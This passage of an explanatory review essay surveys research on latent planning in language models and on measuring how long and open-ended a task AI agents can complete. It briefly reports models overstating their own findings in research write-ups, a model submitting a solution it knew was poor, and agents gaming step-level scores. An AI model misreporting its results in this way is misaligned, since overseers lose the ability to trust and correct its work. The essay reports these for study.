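The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. The researchers trained a second network to approximate Haiku's computations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as a particular word or sound.

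They then gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues changed these features to test whether they affected what Haiku wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and it replaced "like a starving", which suits a rabbit, with a phrase that suited a habit. When they added a feature for "green", Haiku wrote toward that word, even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". These changes had an effect only when made at the line break.

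In a random sample of 25 other poems, Haiku ended its line with the added word, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Haiku wrote natural lines ending in the added word even when that word broke the rhyme.

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, so at least one language model can choose a word in advance and write toward it. It is less clear how often Haiku does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their features didn't capture some plans or Haiku sometimes writes without planning ahead. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

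### Other models, other results

Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, seems to complete the same couplet without planning ahead. It followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found no feature that both represented a later word and shaped the words leading up to it. The features for "habit" affected the output only when Gemma reached the last word.

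But the same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires an extra instruction containing the number 1. Gemma represented that "1" before it wrote the comma introducing the instruction. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature representing the "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Gemma improvised on similar tasks, and sometimes at the next token, so whether a model plans can depend on the task as much as on the model.

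Nainani and colleagues also compared Gemma with its base version, which hadn't had instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The base model planned in some of the programming tasks, but less successfully than the tuned model. This fits the view that further training often strengthens abilities that pretraining has left weak.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to look for an effect of size. One task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if "accountant" will follow it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

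The models had features for "accountant" at this point. Setting them to zero made the models that had succeeded less likely to write "an", and multiplying them by five made the models that had failed more likely to write it. These changes had almost no effect when the right word was "a", which the models would have written by default. The features worked mainly through other features that promote "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen froze the rest of the network so that the "accountant" features could only affect the output directly, the effect was much weaker.

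In a similar task, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that answer to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming gave weaker results. Qwen3-14B rhymed about 60% of its couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it met the first condition. But the altered second line made the new rhyme no more likely than the original second line did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

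### Where the rhyme comes from

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a very different conclusion from tests of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They call latent planning a universal mechanism, found even in the smallest models. Their method needs no features. To turn rhymes with "sing" into rhymes with "light", they add a steering vector

v = 1.5 × (x̄_light − x̄_sing)

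to the activations at a single token. Each x̄ is the average activation at that position over 85 first lines with the given rhyme. One couplet began "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", and Gemma-2-9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the steering vector it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in each second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the line's last word and had the model complete it without seeing the first line. The prompt then contained no line to rhyme with, but all the models still produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering also changed the article before the answer to a question from "a" to "an", or the reverse.

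However, the steering worked at the last word of the first line in every model, and also at the line break in only a few. Changing the activations at the last word may just make the model treat the line as if it ended differently. The model would then rhyme with the new ending whether or not it had planned anything.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished between these possibilities in 14 models from three families. They ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the activations at one token from one run into the other and counted how often the resulting second line rhymed with the last word from the run they had copied from. The table shows the results for four models when the activations were copied at every layer at once.

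| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. In the other 13 models, copying activations at the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. They used only five pairs of lines, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to be chance.

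Most open models therefore seem to look back at the first line whenever they need the rhyme. They can still choose words that lead up to the rhyme, which would explain why Maar and colleagues found traces of backward planning everywhere. Choosing an ending before starting the line, as Haiku did, seems much rarer. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3 70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B.

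Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning, because a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. They suspect that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts would encourage planning more, but they didn't test this.

### Internal plans in a game-playing network

A network that isn't a language model offers some support for this idea. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without being given a world model or a search procedure.

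Probes could read, for each square of the board, whether the network would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles it started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans also improved when Bush and colleagues made it wait five moves before acting.

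Researchers tested whether a network's plans controlled its moves by building puzzles with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activations so that it represented the short route as one it would never take. With edits to the third layer, the network took the long route itself in 98.8% of the puzzles and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

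This is stronger evidence of planning than the rhyming studies, because the plans cover many dependent moves and the network revises them. The result also shows that reinforcement learning can produce internal planning. But this network's activations are laid out like the board, with a place for each square, and it performs several rounds of computation before every move. A language model has neither advantage, although it can do extra computation by writing a chain of thought.

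### Working out the right choice and making another

A model may not act on the right answer even when it has written it down. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this "knowing-doing gap" in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a gambling task. The model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from a row of buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own average. It has to try the buttons often enough to find the best one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

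A standard method called UCB scores the buttons much as RAP's tree search scores moves, adding a bonus for rarely tried options. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even then, it usually chose the best button among those it had already tried (58%) rather than the one it had scored highest (21%). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%, but the pattern is the same.

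The model also tended to stick with what had worked when it wasn't following UCB. With ten buttons, it had tried only about 65% of them after 50 presses, and it rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. When a program made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. So its main weakness was exploring, and it used the results well once it had them.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons Gemma-2-2B tried by 12 percentage points, and adding a reward for pressing a new button raised it further, from 50% to 70%. The training also raised the model's average result in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

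Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because the 87% figure comes from the 27-billion-parameter model before any such training, and the models they trained had 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They do show directly that the trained models explored more and chose better. A small model trained to imitate records of UCB's choices did about as well as UCB itself, so closing the gap doesn't necessarily require rewards.

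### The belief-action gap

An agent can act badly because it misunderstands the situation, values the wrong outcome, or fails to act on what it believes or values. Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step the model saw the whole map, reasoned and chose one of four directions, for a total of 3,194 decisions.

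Their measure needs two estimates. Probes read the model's activations and give a probability q(s) for each state s the model might take itself to be in. A second model, fitted to the agent's choices, estimates how much the agent values each state, written g(s). If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the belief-action gap for a chosen action a is

R = max over a′ of E_q[ g(T(s, a′)) ] − E_q[ g(T(s, a)) ]

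where E_q is the average over the states, weighted by q. The gap is zero if the agent chose the best action given its estimated belief, and grows as the choice gets worse by that standard.

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell 1 and a 20% chance that it is in cell 2. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 2, while moving up leads to a state worth 1 from either. Moving right is then worth 1.6 on average and moving up is worth 1. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.6.

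Okcu and colleagues compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when made to answer immediately. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the probes became less accurate at reading the model's position. They identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and came within one cell 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. This may be because the model still had access to the map, so its position no longer had to be stored in the last few tokens, which the probes read.

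A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap, even if the model acts no more consistently. If the probes in the example had given each cell a 50% chance, moving right and moving up would both be worth 1, so moving up would leave no gap. Okcu and colleagues also calculated the average loss compared with the best action in each possible state. This fell less, from 0.681 to 0.582, and hardly changed for states that the probes hadn't trained on (0.700 to 0.670). The value estimates were also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the agent's choices among four directions before reasoning, barely better than guessing, and 45.2% after reasoning.

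Their experiments with the reasoning text are more convincing. When they gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, it put a probability of 60–67% on the action from that other decision and only 13–17% on its original one. Adding one sentence that called the second-best action correct often changed the model's choice. This worked every time when the model gave its eventual action a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

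In tests by Okcu and colleagues, the model's written reasoning affected its actions far more than its activations did. They chose tokens whose activations showed how decided the model was, and pushed those activations toward a particular action. The model switched to that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push. Replacing all the activations at those tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. Other edits to the activations might work better.

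The model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly committed to an action, the preference had usually settled about 500 tokens earlier. The preferred action seldom changed because the model corrected a mistake about the map. Only 14 of 682 changes came with a change in whether the model described its surroundings correctly. In three examples, the text correctly described a wall blocking the way, but the model still moved into it.

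### Missed medical hazards

If a model has information that it fails to use, strengthening the right activations might correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases (45%), but a probe trained on its activations would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

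Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The subtraction isn't valid, because one figure measures ranking and the other counts detected hazards. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than danger. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that could only tell doctors' text from patients' messages would score about 83%. The activations probably contain information about hazards that the model doesn't use, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

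The table shows how well four ways of changing the activations corrected the mistakes. The first used Steerling-8B, a model built around medical concepts that people can adjust, and the others used Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting concepts linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthening 20 features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
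| Small push toward the activations of detected hazards | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Push ten times as strong, one layer later | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting concept features worked no better than adjusting random ones. The strong push helped, but it left three-quarters of the mistakes uncorrected. The features may have failed more because of the tool than the model, since Basu and colleagues derived them from only about 63,000 tokens. Still, finding information inside a model is evidently much easier than making the model act on it.

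### What this implies for frontier models

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the language models in these experiments are open, and most are small. Haiku is two years old and was never Anthropic's strongest model. The successes and failures of such models don't carry over to today's leading ones in the same way.

If a small model can plan a word in advance, the way language models are built doesn't prevent it. Larger models probably do so more often, since Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, found more planning as size increased. But Llama-3 70B shows that a bigger model doesn't always rely on a plan when a smaller one does. Planning a word is also much simpler than planning a sequence of actions that could interfere with one another. None of these studies found a language model planning such a sequence without writing the plan down.

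Failures are harder to extrapolate to newer models. Gemma-2-27B ignored its own calculations, but it lacked the training in long reasoning that leading models now get. Some recent models write valid plans of more than 200 steps, so they must rarely go against their own reasoning, at least on those tasks. But Claude Opus 4.5, in METR's example, still submitted a solution it had identified as poor.

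Leading models also do much of their planning in a chain of thought, so they can plan well without much latent planning. Latent planning matters more to people who read that chain of thought to check what a model intends. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex latent planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but this is reassuring only about models of that size. Testing the leading closed models this way requires access to their activations, so outsiders need the developers' help.

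## Do planning abilities carry over to long and open-ended work?

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, never repairs a mistake, and fails if any step is wrong. Its chance of completing a 100-step plan is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of completing a 69-step plan is about 50%. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 693-step plan. That improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete plans about ten times as long at the same success rate.

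The arithmetic fits a remark in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for each step. But agents can repair mistakes, which changes the sum. If an agent makes an error on a share ε of its steps, and notices and repairs a share r of those errors, its chance of getting through n steps is

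P = (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and nine in ten errors repaired, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%. Catching nine in ten errors is thus as good as making a tenth as many, apart from the time the repairs take. (LeCun's argument that errors in generated text must accumulate sets r to zero.)

How well agents repair their errors depends partly on the task, because they do it best when something outside the model, such as a failed test, reveals the error. Software tests can reveal an error within minutes. An agent that bases a business plan on a wrong guess about customers may not find out for months, and by then much of its other work depends on the guess.

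### Long tasks, long contexts and lasting memory

Chen and colleagues use "horizon gap" to mean that models handle single steps much better than the agents built on them handle long tasks. They also distinguish long tasks, long contexts and lasting memory, which people often treat as the same thing. A long task requires many steps that depend on earlier ones. A long context is a large amount of text that the model can take in at once. Lasting memory keeps information available at later steps or in later sessions.

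A system can have any one of these without the others. An assistant that stores a user's favorite airline between sessions has lasting memory, even if it only answers short questions. A harness can let a model with a short context work on a long task by summarizing earlier work. A model with a very long context may still retain nothing after the session ends.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a useful distinction between long tasks and large collections of short ones. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Finding a sentence in ten million words of text can be divided in the same way. But debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

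A larger context window therefore helps with only part of the problem. An agent may drift from the goal even when its context contains its instructions and all its earlier decisions.

### How METR measures time horizons

To measure how long a task is, METR pays skilled people to complete it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed it, a researcher estimates the time. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

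p = σ(β(log h − log t)),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. Its 80% horizon, the length at which p is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

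A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's results also suggest that random slips explain only some failures. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on about 1 task in 64. Some long tasks evidently contain a step that the model can't do at all, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one. Better error checking wouldn't help much with such steps.

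### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article from the same day, METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

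*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing coverage in The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The figure presumably refers to METR's usual 50% success rate. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth per year.

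This is faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

### How far to trust the numbers

The horizons are rough estimates. In a March 2026 analysis of the earlier suite, METR judged that the choice of tasks mattered most and could often halve or double a model's horizon. It also found that only 80% of researchers' estimates of a task's length were within a factor of four of the true value. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated as a group, since a task can rank among the longest because someone guessed too high. In the January version of the suite, METR had measured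 human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are also estimates.

The curve can also give a model a lower score for a strictly better record. When METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model early in the year, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which raised the model's predicted success rate on very long tasks.

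The doubling time is more reliable because many of these errors cancel. If every human time were 2.3 times too long, a horizon of 40 hours would really be about 17, but it would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look easier than they are, and correcting for this could change the doubling time.

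A steady doubling also doesn't mean that the tasks get harder at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how often 26 AI systems succeeded at them. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

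### Work that is hard to check

METR's new suite includes a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. The best models are improving at this, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgment, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

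Reinforcement learning offers a natural explanation, because it needs a way to score attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as a case where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. If it takes six months to learn whether a direction was fruitful, a developer can't collect thousands of scored attempts. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a set of benchmark trends. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

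The gap also appears in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organization expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of general capability. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on tasks that are easy to check.

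Naam, an author and investor, tried to measure the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

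The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR times people who are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project could work much faster, so the same work counts as shorter inside a company. The longer figures are also extrapolations, not measurements by METR. But these reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole factor of 30, and METR's own earlier research also suggests that the gap is real. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

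Chen and colleagues point to another way benchmarks can mislead. A single pass-or-fail result is less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score individual steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. If the training and evaluation scores rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent can improve on both without finishing more real work.

### Problems nobody had solved

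All these tasks partly resemble the training data, since people have done similar work before. Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test of whether a model can use its knowledge to pursue a goal nobody has reached.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős thought that even in the best arrangement, the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

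Many more results followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

Djbinder found no evidence that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples, which a system might reach by trying enormous numbers of candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Blind search is also very unlikely to find some counterexamples. In July 2026 the model Fable helped find one to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this counterexample can be verified quickly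 but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only recombine plans they have read. While a model works on an open problem, nobody can tell it whether it is getting closer, so it has to judge which partial results are worth pursuing. The count includes only solved problems, not failed attempts, so it doesn't show how reliably models can do this.

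### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has tested models on AI research, where the problems are less tidy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its InnovationEval, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own mistakes by acting as its own teacher. This resembles the form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has also seen feedback. The models hadn't seen the paper, and any method that brought the same improvement would have counted.

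GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods themselves.

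The comparison is demanding because the human paper was itself a success picked from many projects. Most researchers with the same budget probably wouldn't have matched it either. The comparison also rests on a single method. The overstated write-ups are more worrying than the low scores, because an agent that misjudges its own results can't correct its course.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reports much more favorable results for a narrower skill, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every person and model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

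The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the difference. They also tested different abilities. A researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment without having original ideas to test. Choosing experiments is still a form of planning under uncertainty, and a model that does this better than the best of 24 experts has learned more than how to carry out instructions.

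A complete research project is both long and open-ended. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that thinks of ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this result shows that the system can complete a project to a passable standard, but shows little about whether the ideas were important.

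### What the successes share

When a task has a definite answer, developers can train on rewards, an agent can catch its own errors, and a system can keep one success from many attempts. A proof checker can pick out the one correct proof among 500 attempts, but somebody choosing among 500 proposals for a research program would have to read them all and might still choose the wrong one.

InnovationEval shows that a definite score isn't enough. The models could measure how much each of their methods improved training, but they found nothing nearly as good as the human method. One likely reason is that each attempt is expensive. A model can test a step of a proof by thinking about it, but to test a new training method it has to train another model and wait for noisy results, so thousands of dollars pay for relatively few tests.

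In the mathematical successes, the models also had the advantage that people had already chosen the goal. Erdős had stated his conjecture precisely, and mathematicians agreed that it was worth settling. METR's evaluation-design task required the models to work out what was worth measuring as well as how to measure it, and a good method is no use if the model chooses the wrong thing to measure.

### Credit for the model and the harness

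Chen and colleagues consider it one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems to determine how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness, though they think the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the open-source Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both, which allows a rough comparison.

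| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Changing the software never changed a horizon by much more than a factor of 1.5, and some of that was chance. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the horizon more than 30-fold in both systems. Both systems are fairly plain, so the table doesn't show what an elaborate harness could add. Its results are consistent with the harness comparisons on software repairs, where the choice of model also mattered more. *TasteVal* supports the same conclusion for research decisions, because every participant had the same coding agent. The AI Scientist is harder to judge, since Clune credits a complex system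 built around the models.

People also deserve some of the credit for research at the leading companies. A METR study in November suggested that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But according to the *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, AI systems propose and test their own ideas only in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents that complete long, well-defined tasks can therefore greatly speed up a company's work, even if the company doesn't yet trust them to choose which tasks are worth doing.
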